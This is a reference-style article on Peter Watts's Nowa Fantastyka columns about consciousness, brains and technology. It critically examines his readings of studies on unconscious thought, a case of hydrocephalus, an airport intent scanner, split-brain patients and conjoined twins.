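# Peter Watts's Nowa Fantastyka columns on brains, consciousness and thinking machines

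## The column, its dates and the idea behind it

Peter Watts is a Canadian science fiction writer who trained as a marine biologist. From 2011 to 2019 he wrote a monthly non-fiction column for *Nowa Fantastyka*, a Polish magazine of fantasy and science fiction. Several of the columns deal with brains, consciousness and machines. They start from an idea central to his earlier novel *Blindsight* (2006), that a creature could be very intelligent without being conscious. The column ended about three years before ChatGPT appeared, when hardly anyone had held a real conversation with a thinking machine.

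### Watts and the magazine

Watts trained as a marine biologist. The SF Encyclopedia's *Watts, Peter* says he was born in 1958 and published his first genre story, "A Niche", in 1990. His CV lists a master's thesis on where harbour porpoises live in the Bay of Fundy, a 1991 doctorate on when harbour seals haul themselves out of the water, and then two years as a postdoctoral fellow with the International Marine Mammal Association. According to *About the Author*, the short biography on his website, he spent ten years collecting degrees and another ten trying to make a living from them. This background probably matters for what follows, because ecologists ask about a trait's benefits and drawbacks for an animal, and Watts asks the same about consciousness.

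The magazine began in 1982 as *Fantastyka* and became *Nowa Fantastyka* ("New Fantasy") in 1990, after 79 issues. In *„Fantastyka” (bibliografia zawartości)*, a bibliography of those early issues, Wioletta Radzijewska (2017) calls it probably the most popular Polish monthly for fantastic literature and science fiction, and a pioneer of its kind in the country. Watts had readers in Poland before he had a column. The Polish translation of *Blindsight* won two Polish awards for the best foreign novel of 2008, and the magazine also printed his fiction in translation, including the stories "The Island" and "Giants". The May 2015 issue carried both one of his columns on the brain and eleven pages of his short story *Bilans zysków i strat* (2015).

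Watts gives the limit for a column as 6,000 characters including spaces, or about a thousand words of English. In a piece for the magazine *Clarkesworld*, which Tachyon Publications excerpted in *Tachyon tidbits featuring Jacob Weisman, Peter Watts, Harlan Ellison, and Alastair Reynolds*, he named critique and "crunchy science" among the things he pushed on his blog and in *Nowa Fantastyka*. The two columns from spring 2015 fit that description. Each explains a published paper, one from a law review and one from the neuroscience literature, in a few jokey paragraphs, ties it to something in Watts's own fiction and then speculates about where it might lead. A thousand words leaves little room for weighing the paper against its critics, which matters when a column relies heavily on a single finding.

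The dates 2011 to 2019 come from a single line in Watts's CV. Everything else known about the timing fits them. Individual columns date from 2014 and 2015, and in April 2019 Watts still spoke of the magazine as somewhere he had been writing essays. "Monthly" may slightly overstate how often the column ran. *Majowa "NowaFantasyka"* (2013), the May 2013 table of contents published by the Polish site Fahrenheit, names that month's article writers and does not include Watts, though one issue isn't enough to tell how often he missed a month.

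Watts probably did not resume the column regularly between 2019 and 2024. His CV includes work from 2024, such as an essay for *The Atlantic* that March, but still ends the column in 2019, and it would very likely list a regular return in between. No later column has turned up in other sources, though the search has been limited, and the CV doesn't cover anything after 2024. The magazine's own tables of contents would settle the matter.

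### Telling a column from a blog post

Most English readers know the columns from Watts's blog at rifters.com, where he reposted many of them, often months late and generally at greater length. The blog also holds hundreds of thousands of words unrelated to the columns. Watts sometimes added a note identifying a post as a column. Above "The Weakest Link", which he posted in January 2019 (*Archive for January, 2019*), he explained that he had written it as a column in 2014 and had somehow never put it online. He introduced "The Split-brain Universe" as an extended "remix" of a *Nowa Fantastyka* piece. Other posts have no such note. *HemiHive, in Hiding*, about twins with joined brains, is close to the columns in subject and manner, but nothing on the blog page links it to the magazine.

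The other route is a book, *Peter Watts Is an Angry Sentient Tumor*, a collection of more than fifty essays that the San Francisco publisher Tachyon brought out in November 2019. Tachyon's Jacob Weisman had proposed it. In an April 2019 blog post of the same title, Watts described sending in more than twice the agreed number of words and leaving the publisher to choose. The book mixes columns with much other writing. A *Booklist* review on Tachyon's page for the book describes essays from the blog "and other sources" going back to 2004, seven years before the column began.

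The date lines under the titles distinguish columns from blog posts. Watts's *No Brainer* (2015) has two dates, May 2015 for *Nowa Fantastyka* and 28 July 2015 for the blog. Watts's *Life in the FAST Lane* (2015) has only a magazine date, April 2015, which suggests that he never reposted it. Watts's *Why I Suck* (2013), on a British zombie series, has only a blog date, so it counts as a blog post. A title's topic doesn't show whether a piece was a column. "Cambridge Analytica and the Other Turing Test" and "The Cylon Solution" both sound like columns about machines, but without a date line or a note from Watts, neither belongs on a list of columns.

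These are the pieces on minds, machines and the risks of technology that a date line or a note from Watts ties to the magazine:

| Column | Magazine issue | Repost on the blog | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Life in the FAST Lane" | April 2015 | No blog date in the book | Airport scanners meant to detect criminal intent |
| "No Brainer" | May 2015 | 28 July 2015 | People with normal intelligence and very little brain tissue |
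| "The Split-brain Universe" | Month unknown | Before January 2019 | Whether things other than brains might be conscious |

It is a short list for eight years of monthly columns, and there must be others.

Even the text of a confirmed column may differ from what Polish readers saw. The magazine printed "No Brainer" in May 2015, but the book's version cites a post by the science blogger Neuroskeptic whose web address dates it to 26 July 2015. Watts must have added that passage when he reposted the column two days after Neuroskeptic's post, so anyone who quotes the book as "the May 2015 column" is partly quoting text written in July. The book may contain further changes, since Watts asked Tachyon to leave room for rewrites of older posts. These changes don't alter his general line of argument, but they matter for establishing what he thought in a particular year.

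### Intelligence without consciousness

*Consciousness* here means subjective experience. By the philosopher Thomas Nagel's test, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. A person with a toothache passes this test, and a thermostat presumably does not. Watts often calls this kind of experience "sentience." *Intelligence* is the ability to solve problems and act effectively, with or without subjective experience. A chess program can beat every living player, and we can see that it plays well without knowing whether it enjoys winning.

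Self-awareness is narrower than consciousness, though the word "consciousness" is often used for both. An animal might feel pain without any idea of itself as the one in pain. Classics of Science Fiction's review *Blindsight by Peter Watts* (2026) states the novel's premise in terms of "conscious self-awareness", which combines the two. Watts imagines a capable mind that experiences nothing, which is more unsettling than a creature that merely lacks a concept of itself.

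The Turing test concerns intelligence rather than consciousness. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the vague question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. The result depends only on behaviour. A dog would fail, though few people doubt that dogs feel things. A machine that passed would show that it could talk like a person, but it might or might not feel anything.

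Watts told John Knych, in the interview *Peter Watts*, that *Blindsight* goes back to his postdoctoral years in Guelph, Ontario, when he was reading a volume of natural history essays edited by the biologist Richard Dawkins. He remembered Dawkins remarking that one can imagine a robot made of meat doing everything people do. The novel explores the question this raises, which is what experience is for if such a robot could do without it.

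In Watts's *Blindsight*, a human crew travels to the edge of the solar system to meet an alien object that calls itself Rorschach. It talks to them in fluent English, which it learned from human radio traffic. The ship's linguist comes to suspect that it is only matching patterns of words and doesn't understand what it is saying. Here Watts borrows from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man in a closed room answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word of the language. The crew later captures some of the scramblers, the creatures that live inside Rorschach. The scramblers are much better than humans at solving problems, but the crew's biologist concludes that they are not conscious.

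The title refers to blindsight, a real condition. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, yet when pressed to guess, they can point to objects there far more often than chance. This is about the best real-world hint that useful processing can go on without experience, but it is a weak one. Blindsight is much worse than sight, patients usually have to be prompted to use it, and some researchers suspect that a faint conscious impression remains.

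Readers don't quite agree on what the novel claims. Classics of Science Fiction takes the point to be that intelligent aliens *can exist* without consciousness. The *Booklist* reviewer says Watts's essays question whether consciousness is *useful*. Watts goes further in *Why I Suck*, where he describes the surgically made zombie soldiers of his 2014 novel *Echopraxia* as suited to missions in which self-awareness might be an "impediment". These are three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

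**Consciousness is not necessary for intelligence.** This is the most modest of the three claims, and a single clear case would prove it. Watts invented the scramblers, so they can show only that the idea is coherent. With any real candidate, it is hard to establish that it has no experience. The Classics of Science Fiction reviewer finds the premise much easier to accept now that billions of people talk to chatbots that don't have consciousness, then adds, "At least we hope they don't." Chatbots support the claim only if that hope is correct. The word "necessary" is also ambiguous, since consciousness may be necessary for intelligence in brains made of neurons but not in some quite different kind of system.

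**Consciousness has no function.** This claim is about creatures that are conscious, including humans, and it doesn't follow from the more modest claim that intelligence doesn't require consciousness. Bats can hunt in total darkness, so sight isn't necessary for catching prey at night, but it still helps owls do so. Similarly, unconscious aliens could be brilliant even if consciousness has a function in humans. In a classic 1874 comparison, the biologist T. H. Huxley likened consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work but contributes nothing to it. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. It has the awkward implication that the feeling of pain has never caused anyone to say "that hurts".

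*Blindsight* gets its horror from the claim that consciousness is a handicap. The scramblers do better than humans partly because they have no self, and characters in the book argue that awareness is slow, uses energy and interferes with the systems that do the real work. Taken strictly, this contradicts Huxley's whistle analogy, since something with no effects can't slow anything down. The two are compatible only if "no function" means "no benefit", or if the handicap comes from the brain tissue that produces experience rather than from the experience itself. Watts's position allows either reading, but they are different theories.

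Anyone who claims consciousness is a handicap also has to explain why natural selection hasn't removed it. The handicap might be small, consciousness might be a by-product of something too useful to lose, or humans might not have met a competitor without it, which is roughly the situation in the novel. Each explanation makes the claim harder to test, because it gives a reason why the handicap might not show. An experiment in which people did the same task with and without consciousness, and did better without it, would help, but it is hard to arrange. Researchers can much more easily stop people from *deliberating* by distracting them for a few minutes, but distracted people are still awake and having experiences.

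## The 2015 columns on what consciousness and brain tissue are for

In "False Prophecy", a column from the first half of 2015, Watts wrote that he had stolen nearly all of his successful predictions from technical reports. The one exception was his own idea that consciousness might be a side effect people would be better off without. Psychologists had since published distraction experiments that seemed to support him, and the column is about a new paper suggesting that the psychologists were wrong. His note above the repost calls it a "months-old" column, so it belongs on the list of confirmed columns, though the month of the issue is unknown. In "No Brainer", from that May, he similarly asks how much brain tissue a clever person needs.

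### Choosing a car after a word puzzle

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis introduced the standard experiment in 2004. Participants read 48 facts about four imaginary cars, one at a time. One car has more good points than the others and counts as the right answer. Half of the participants then think about the cars for three minutes, while the others spend that time on a word-search puzzle, which keeps them from deliberating. Then everybody picks a car. Dijksterhuis claimed that the puzzle group chose better when there were many facts to weigh. He thought that unconscious thinking continues during the puzzle and can handle far more information than conscious thinking. Psychologists call the claimed result the *unconscious thought advantage*.

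Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, pooled six early experiments by supporters of the idea and found that 62% of the distracted participants picked the best option, compared with 31% of those who deliberated. Watts first read about such findings while correcting the proofs of *Blindsight*, and was delighted because they seemed to show that conscious thought gets in the way of good decisions in ordinary people, something he had invented for the novel's aliens.

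By 2015, roughly half of the published attempts to repeat the result had failed. Supporters blamed the details of the failed experiments. In 2011 they published a list of conditions that strengthened the effect, such as using a word-search puzzle instead of anagrams. Nieuwenstein and colleagues met these conditions and tested 399 first-year psychology students in Amsterdam, about ten times the usual number. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after a puzzle. The students chose the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.30). When only first choices are counted, which makes the experiment more like the earlier ones, 55.6% of the deliberators and 55.2% of the puzzle-solvers chose the best option.

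Nieuwenstein and colleagues also combined their result with 60 earlier ones. Of the 61, 45 showed no significant difference, 4 favoured deliberation and 12, all from fairly small studies, favoured distraction. On average distraction helped a little, by 0.15 standard deviations. After a correction for small studies with the opposite result that had probably gone unpublished, that fell to 0.018, which is practically nothing.

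### Watts's reading of the result

Watts deserves some credit for devoting a column to the best evidence against his favourite idea. He reported that the distracted group had still been 5% more accurate, but that the difference was not significant this time. He argued that the new results could show at most that nonconscious decisions are as good as conscious ones. "Consciousness confers no advantage," he wrote, and he asked what it is good for, then. He had retreated from claiming that consciousness is a handicap to claiming that it has no function, and he was open about his disappointment.

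The 5% figure is slightly off, since the gap was 3.7 percentage points, or about 6% in relative terms. More importantly, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two things are equal. Going by the percentages and the number of students, the true difference could plausibly lie between about 3 points in favour of deliberation and about 10 points in favour of distraction, so the experiment can't rule out a modest advantage for either.

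The study by Nieuwenstein and colleagues is much better at ruling out a large benefit from distraction than a small one. They calculated that their data were 7.83 times more likely if distraction made no difference than if it helped as much as supporters' experiments had suggested. They added that this figure would shrink if they compared "no difference" with a smaller benefit.

Nobody in the experiment decided anything without consciousness, and a larger sample would not fix that problem. The puzzle group consciously read all 48 facts, with instructions to form a good impression of each option. The two groups differed only in what they did for the next few minutes. If those minutes made no difference, then *further deliberation* brings no advantage in this sort of choice, which is a far narrower conclusion than Watts's. There may also have been little left to deliberate about, since students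 who could stop whenever they liked took an average of 23 seconds.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggested that participants had already made up their minds while reading. Watts called this explanation self-defeating, because it would make conscious analysis irrelevant for both groups. He has a point about the three minutes. But the quotation he gave for the explanation, in which people form judgments "subconsciously and quickly" and then rationalise them, does not appear in the paper's discussion. Nieuwenstein and colleagues wrote that people form opinions *rapidly*. An opinion formed quickly while reading about a car may still depend on consciously reading about it.

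In the comments under the repost, Watts also argued that computers have played chess for years, presumably without consciousness, so problem-solving doesn't require it in principle. This argument doesn't depend on the experiment, and it supports only the modest claim that consciousness isn't necessary for intelligence. Watts mentioned one proposal for what consciousness does in humans, that it vetoes decisions the brain has already made, but he saw no reason why a veto would have to be self-aware.

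### What a significant P-value leaves out

Nieuwenstein and colleagues blamed many of the positive findings on small samples. Watts also objected to this, replying that "A significant P-value has already taken sample size into account." A P-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when this probability is below 5%. Watts is right that if there is no real effect, small and large studies have the same 5% chance of a significant result.

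However, someone reading a significant finding wants to know how likely it is to be real, and that depends on the study's *power*, the chance that it detects an effect which exists. Small studies have low power. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true:

| | Studies with 20% power | Studies with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that pass the test | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
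| False hypotheses that pass the test | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Share of positive findings that are false | 69% | 36% |

The P-value threshold is the same in both columns, and so is the number of false alarms. The small studies find fewer of the true effects, so false alarms make up a larger share of their findings. The exact percentages depend on how many hypotheses were true. If 500 of the 1,000 were true, the shares would be 20% for the small studies and about 6% for the others.

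This also answers another of Watts's objections. Nieuwenstein and colleagues had listed differences between participants, such as motivation and memory, that small groups may not balance out. Watts replied that such noise is more likely to hide a real pattern than to create a false one. That's true, but low power means that a study is likely to miss a real pattern. Selective publication adds to the problem, because journals may print a surprising result from 40 people and reject a dull one from another 40.

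The table is an illustration, and the real literature may not be that bad. Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) analyzed 534 statistical tests from 44 articles and estimated their average power at about 30%, although 64% of the tests were significant. This gap strongly suggests selective reporting. The analysis also implies that up to 12% of the significant results could be false, or up to 49% allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. Some of the tests addressed side questions, so the analysis doesn't establish how many false findings concern the unconscious thought advantage itself.

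### The unconscious thought advantage since 2015

Dijksterhuis objected that the combined analysis had left out some experiments, and said that evidence for the effect was "growing quickly", in Scientific American's *Unconscious Thought Not So Smart after All*, a news report from the week of publication. The psychologist Brian Nosek, who helped found a large project to repeat psychology experiments, still expected the underlying theory to survive.

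The evidence since then has mostly gone against the effect. Two studies in *Do Not Think Carefully?* (2019) found that a period of distraction made people no better at spotting lies than deliberating or answering at once. Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, ran three apartment-choosing experiments with 822 people and found an advantage for distraction in the first two but not the third. In the second, the advantage appeared only among people who had an easy distracting task and whom the researchers didn't interrupt to ask about their thoughts. People who judged the apartments immediately did about as well as everyone else, which fits the suggestion that participants make up their minds while reading. However, *Unconscious processing of prototype heuristics in scientific innovation problem-solving* (2023) found that distraction helped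 with the easier creative problems.

Distraction very probably has no large, general advantage. It might have a small one under particular conditions, but that would be a weak foundation for a theory of what consciousness is for. Some psychologists now doubt the unconscious mind's abilities more broadly. *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, by Dewey, recounts Ben Newell and David Shanks's argument in their 2023 book *Open Minded* that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate. Newell prefers to picture the mind as an upside-down iceberg, with most of it above the water, according to UNSW's *We're in control* (2023). Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) describe a long-running split in the field between researchers who think unconscious processing extends to high-level abilities such as working memory and those who think it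 is limited to automatic, well-practised responses.

Experiments that hide the information itself from awareness address Watts's question more directly than a word puzzle does. *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* reports that stimuli participants hadn't consciously perceived did not reliably influence complex decisions that required holding information in mind, comparing it with what they knew and applying a rule. The finding hints that conscious perception is useful for reasoning in several steps, but it is another null result and calls for the same caution as the one Watts wrote about.

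### The student with "virtually no brain"

"No Brainer" begins with a patient who had haunted Watts for decades. In 1980 the journalist Roger Lewin wrote an article in *Science*, "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", about the work of John Lorber, a British paediatrician who studied hydrocephalus, a buildup of fluid in the cavities inside the brain. One of Lorber's patients was a student with a first-class degree in mathematics, an IQ of 126 and, in the article's phrase, "virtually no brain". A scan showed fluid with a thin lining of tissue around it where most of the brain should have been. According to Watts, the student did not know anything was wrong until a doctor noticed that his head was a little large.

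Watts thought he had found a possible explanation in *Revisiting Hydrocephalus as a Model to Study Brain Resilience* (Oliveira, Pinto and colleagues, 2012), which proposed that the answer might lie in *small-world networks*. In these networks, the nodes form tightly connected clusters, and a few longer links join the clusters. Signals can cross such a network in a few steps without much wiring, and the network can keep working after losing some of its parts. Watts himself pointed out that normal brains presumably have small-world networks too, so the networks alone can't explain why some patients do so well. He guessed that these patients had especially well-developed ones.

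He then made a much bigger leap, reasoning that if a sliver of brain can do the work of a whole one, the right kind of stress must have made that tissue vastly more effective, and doctors might one day apply the same stress to a healthy brain. He wrote of boosting the tissue's function "by literal orders of magnitude", but doing a whole brain's work with 5% of the tissue would be a 20-fold gain, a little over one order of magnitude. More importantly, nothing in the case suggests that a whole brain would respond the same way. A repair process might stop once it had brought a damaged brain up to normal.

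*Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that if 5% of our brain tissue were enough, natural selection should have got rid of most of it, because it uses a lot of energy. Gwern adds that if Watts were right, the boosting process should sometimes switch on by accident in people with undamaged brains and make them superhuman, but nobody has met such a person. Gwern had put this point to Watts in the comments on the repost in 2015, and another reader joked that such people would have the sense to hide. Gwern's argument against the leap is strong, though it leaves open whether the student's case was real.

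Gwern also compares the brain to artificial neural networks. Engineers can often cut a large trained network down to a much smaller one that performs almost as well, but a network that starts out small usually can't learn the task so well. The spare capacity makes learning easier, even if the finished skill doesn't need all of it. This helps explain how a person could lose brain tissue without losing much ability. The comparison fits people who lose tissue late in life better than people who have had hydrocephalus since childhood, because the latter did much of their learning with whatever tissue they had.

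### How good is the evidence?

There is little evidence for the case itself. Gwern points out that Lewin was retelling Lorber's account, that nobody has said which IQ test the student took or when, and that Lorber apparently never published the data. Watts linked to two further examples, but neither supports his argument. One is a French civil servant with an IQ of 75. The other, as a commenter called Simon noted under Watts's repost, is a woman whose brain has a normal volume in an unusual arrangement. Watts also repeated Lorber's figure that half of the most severe cases have an IQ above 100. The anthropologist John Hawks, whose criticisms Gwern summarises, finds that hard to believe, because only half of healthy people score above 100.

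The scan at the top of the repost doesn't show the mathematics student either. Watts took it from the 2012 paper, which *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience* retracted on 22 July 2016 because of its scans. According to the Human Neuroscience Editorial Office's *Retraction* (2016), the images were integral to the article, but they hadn't come from the authors' laboratories and the authors hadn't credited their source. The authors agreed to the retraction. The notice doesn't address the network hypothesis, which the paper had proposed without testing. The version of "No Brainer" in the 2019 book still relies on the paper in the same way and doesn't mention the retraction.

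Whether the student really had "virtually no brain" depends on the thickness of the lining. Picture the inside of an enlarged skull as a sphere with a radius of 9.5 cm, which is about right for a head 65 cm around. The volume of the lining is the volume of the whole sphere minus that of the fluid-filled sphere inside it:

- For a lining 1 cm thick, (4/3)π(9.5³ − 8.5³) ≈ 1,020 cubic centimetres.
- For a lining 1 mm thick, (4/3)π(9.5³ − 9.4³) ≈ 112 cubic centimetres.

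An ordinary adult brain has a volume of around 1,300 cubic centimetres, so the thicker lining would give the student roughly three-quarters of a normal brain, in an odd shape, and the thinner one less than a tenth. But these figures assume a head far larger than average. In an ordinary skull, with a radius of about 7 cm, linings of the same thickness would hold only about 530 and 61 cubic centimetres. A 1 cm lining would therefore make the case much less mysterious only if the student's head was very large, and Watts says only that it looked "a bit too large" to the doctor.

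Lewin's figure, as Hawks quotes it, is "a millimeter or so". That matches the claim that fluid filled 95% of the skull, which implies a lining 1 to 2 mm thick in either sphere. But Hawks argues that the CT scanners of the 1970s couldn't measure tissue that finely, let alone show that the lining was equally thin all the way round. In the larger sphere, each extra millimetre adds about 110 cubic centimetres, so an error of 3 mm would mean the student had about four times as much brain as Lorber thought.

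Volume may not be the right measure anyway. Neuroskeptic (2015), in *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited*, looked at published scans of similar patients and thought that most of the grey matter, the outer layer that contains the cell bodies of neurons, was intact and in its proper place. The missing tissue seemed to be white matter, the wiring that connects regions, and even some of that might have survived in compressed form, with its fibres packed more tightly than usual. Watts had dismissed compression in a parenthesis ("apparently the answer is: no") without giving a source. Neuroskeptic found no study that had checked for it, and no detailed post-mortem of any such patient's brain.

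## Columns up to 2019 on joined brains, machines and technology risk

In April 2015, within a few months of defending small psychology studies in "False Prophecy", Watts wrote a column about an airport scanner and got the statistics nearly right. The underlying problem in both columns is that when true cases are rare, even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

### The airport scanner

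"Life in the FAST Lane" is about Future Attribute Screening Technology, a US Department of Homeland Security project meant to detect "malintent", the intent to commit a crime, from signs such as heart rate, skin temperature, breathing and eye movements. Its sensors don't touch anyone, and the department had already finished a first round of field tests at an undisclosed location in the northeast, according to BioEdge's *"Pre-crime" terrorist detector field tested in US*. A 2014 law review article arguing that the scanner would violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, prompted the column. In 2007 Watts had written "The Eyes of God", a story about a traveller whose paedophile urges show up on an airport scanner although he has never acted on them. He had expected such machines to be at least two decades away.

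Watts pointed out that the scanner guesses at people's thoughts from their bodies, which react in similar ways to very different thoughts. A passenger it flags might be cheating on a spouse, daydreaming about hitting a customs officer or out of breath from running to the gate. He then imagined a scanner with 99% accuracy at San Francisco's airport, with its 45 million passengers a year, or about 123,000 a day. It would flag more than 1,200 innocent people daily. If one real terrorist came through each day, over 99% of the people flagged would still be innocent. The only accuracy figures he could find were 78% to 80%, from the people building the system. At 80%, the scanner would raise nearly 25,000 false alarms a day.

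His conclusion is correct but his explanation isn't. He wrote that "probabilities compound with sample size", but the result depends on how rare terrorists are. If one in ten of those 123,000 passengers were a terrorist, a 99% accurate scanner would raise about 12,200 correct alarms and 1,100 false ones, so only 8% of the people flagged would be innocent. The airport's total probably includes arriving passengers, which would halve the number of false alarms but hardly change the percentage.

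In the end, he mildly favoured the scanner, at least in North America. He cited a travel industry survey that had ranked US border guards as the world's rudest by a wide margin, and argued that a machine would at least be "paranoid and wrong about everyone equally." He knew that it could pick up prejudices too, since poor people fly less often and may sweat more at the checkpoint, and face recognition was notoriously bad at telling black people apart. But he thought engineers could remove such faults more easily than anyone could remove bigotry from a guard. The Tachyon Publications page for the 2019 book quotes the website io9 on Watts's "pitch-black views on human nature". Those views probably made the machine look better to him by comparison.

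But the scanner wouldn't replace the guards. In Watts's account, anyone it flags is interrogated in a small white room, presumably by the same officials he wanted to take the decision away from. They couldn't question thousands of people a day, so they would have to choose whom to question, and their prejudices would again affect that choice, now with a machine's reading to justify it. His claim that the system is "at least" unbiased also conflicts with the biases he had just listed, which would remain unless someone wanted to fix them.

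In *Second Generation Biometrics and the Future of Geosurveillance*, Swanlund and Schuurman worry that the scanner is part of a shift from checking who people are to predicting what they will do, a problem that greater accuracy wouldn't solve. Watts had explored this shift in "The Eyes of God", but in the column he called the constitutional questions almost irrelevant, because rulers who wanted the technology would change the law or break it. He gave no evidence for this, and he dismissed the questions too quickly. A legal challenge can delay a programme or limit where officials use it, even if it can't stop a determined government.

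### Weapons without a rebellion

In the column, Watts feared officials with a bad tool and nobody to stop them. The scanner itself has no mind or goals. The fiction he wrote about weapons in the same years is similar, though a story is weaker evidence of what an author believes.

"Malak" (2010) follows an autonomous drone whose software takes civilian casualties into account when choosing targets. Watts said in an interview, Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight Peter Watts*, that he had wanted to avoid the cliché of an AI that transcends its programming. The drone never really rebels, but it develops "a sort of moral agency" and finds ways to reach ethical goals within the mathematics it was given. One of the story's epigraphs, reprinted in Opinio Juris' *International Law and Literature* (2012), comes from a 2008 report on military robots. The report argued for a machine that behaved better than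 human soldiers, particularly by committing fewer war crimes, rather than an ethically infallible one. Watts applied the same standard to the scanner five years later.

It's a reasonable standard, but a lot depends on who writes the rules. Under the rule quoted in another epigraph, collateral damage is lawful if it isn't excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Before a drone can apply that rule, somebody has to assign one number to a civilian's life and another to the military advantage. A machine could follow the resulting formula more exactly than any soldier and still kill many people.

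In the book's essays on climate change, Watts also blamed people. Vivian Wagner's review in Strange Horizons quotes one in which he wrote that "the problem is Human Nature" and that only genetic technology could fix it. Someone who feared technology as such would be unlikely to propose using such a drastic one on human beings.

### Cutting a brain in two

On 27 May 2015 the online magazine *Aeon* published an essay by Watts about joining minds together. Watts had titled it "The Bandwidth of a Soul", and in *PW online CV* he calls *Aeon*'s change to "Hive Consciousness" unfortunate. In his blog post *By & About*, he said the essay contained all the neuroscientific speculation from his stories without the fiction. One reader of the post thanked him for including an estimate of the bandwidth of the corpus callosum.

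The corpus callosum is a thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the left and right halves of the brain. From the mid-twentieth century, surgeons cut it in some patients with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. These "split-brain" patients seemed surprisingly normal in everyday life. But each half of the brain receives most of its visual information from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half controls speech. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues flashed a word or picture in the left side of a patient's visual field, so that only the right half of the brain received it. Patients often said they had seen nothing, yet picked out the matching object with their left hand.

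In an interview for Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science*, Watts took this to mean that cutting the brain produces two conscious beings, which then develop different tastes, opinions and even religious beliefs. (The religious example seems to come from a single patient whom the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran described in lectures.) His explanation was that consciousness involves groups of neurons firing in sync across distant parts of the brain. After the operation, signals between the halves have to detour through the lower brain. If they take too long, the halves can't stay in sync, and "'I' decoheres into 'we'". If so, a fast enough connection between two people's brains could turn them into one person.

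The explanation has two problems. Synchrony can't be enough for consciousness, because a generalised epileptic seizure involves a huge amount of it and usually leaves the patient unconscious. The detour also looks fast enough by Watts's own figure. He later put the delay between the two halves of a normal brain at under 400 milliseconds. A signal travelling at one metre per second, which is slow for a long nerve fibre, would cover a 20-centimetre detour in 200 milliseconds, and each relay along the way would add a little more. Low *bandwidth* would be a better explanation, because the lower route might be quick but carry too little information each second.

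### Joining two brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are the natural experiment in the other direction. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of neurons connects their thalami, structures deep in the brain that relay signals from the senses, among other jobs. Watts wrote about them in "HemiHive, in Hiding", a blog post, apparently from mid-2018, that also appears in the 2019 book.

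Watts collected reports by journalists and documentary makers. Each twin can see through the other's eyes and feel what the other feels. Krista's brain receives signals from three legs and one arm, and Tatiana's from three arms and one leg. Their moods rise and fall together, yet Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't. They say they talk "in our heads", and they apparently plan practical jokes without speaking.

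He concluded that the twins were still two people, because the bridge carries less than a corpus callosum and connects the wrong parts of the brain. The explanation has to rest on bandwidth, because a signal could cross the short bridge in well under a tenth of a second. If delay alone decided the matter, the twins ought to be one person.

Whether the twins share *thoughts* is much less clear. One of their neurologists said in 2013 that this hadn't yet been shown. Watts replied that neurons fire in the same way whether they carry a sensation or an abstract idea, so the sceptics should have to prove that no thoughts get across. But the burden of proof belongs to those who claim that thoughts do get across. A telephone and a fax machine can use the same wire, and looking at the wire doesn't show which is in use. Two girls who feel each other's movements and share each other's moods could probably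 coordinate a prank without sharing thoughts. A better test would be to give one twin a word or number without any sensory cue that the other could pick up, and then ask the other what it was.

Nobody seems to have published such a test. Watts found one article on the twins in a student psychology journal, most of it a review of other cases, and a newspaper report of visual experiments whose results were never published. He half-jokingly suggested that the researchers were withholding the data while they polished their Nobel speeches. Readers thought the family might want privacy, or that the doctors might be waiting until the twins could consent. Watts doubted the privacy explanation because camera crews had been in the family's home, but he granted that journals might have stricter rules on consent.

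Another reader made a more interesting objection to Watts's argument that friends talking in a bar can't merge into one mind because speech is slower than communication within a brain. The reader answered that 400 milliseconds is slow or fast only relative to how quickly a mind thinks, so perhaps people would merge if they thought more slowly. Watts objected to leaving the problem to philosophers, but that doesn't answer the point about speed. If the reader is right, no fixed delay separates one mind from two, and engineers couldn't calculate in advance which brain implant would make its users lose their separate selves.

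### A universe with multiple personalities

In the column *The Split-brain Universe*, probably from 2018, Watts responded to "The Universe in Consciousness", a paper by the philosopher Bernardo Kastrup. Panpsychism is the view that everything, including rocks and electrons, is conscious to some degree. Watts had always thought this an "audacious cop-out", because calling consciousness a basic property of matter doesn't explain it. Panpsychists also have to explain how billions of tiny experiences combine into one human mind. Kastrup instead proposes that the whole universe is a single consciousness and that matter is how its thoughts appear to us. But he has to explain why one person can't read another's mind.

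His answer is dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder. If one human mind can split into several personalities cut off from each other, perhaps a cosmic mind can split into people, cats and earthworms. Watts spent much of the column on whether the disorder is real. He noted that diagnoses rise after films and books about it, that personalities often emerge only after a therapist has asked leading questions, and that one patient reported being a lobster. As evidence that it is real, he cited scans in which patients' brains looked different from those of actors playing the part, and a sighted patient whose visual centres apparently shut down when a "blind" personality took over. He acknowledged that the comparison with actors is weak, because they know they are pretending and so differ from someone who sincerely believes in the condition.

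Even if the disorder is exactly what its defenders say, it supports only part of Kastrup's argument. One personality taking over from another shows that a brain can work differently at different times. But Kastrup needs many subjects to exist at once, and whatever separates them has to work in a universe that has no brain. Watts wasn't convinced, though he admitted he couldn't judge the physics, and he liked the idea enough to consider it for his next novel.

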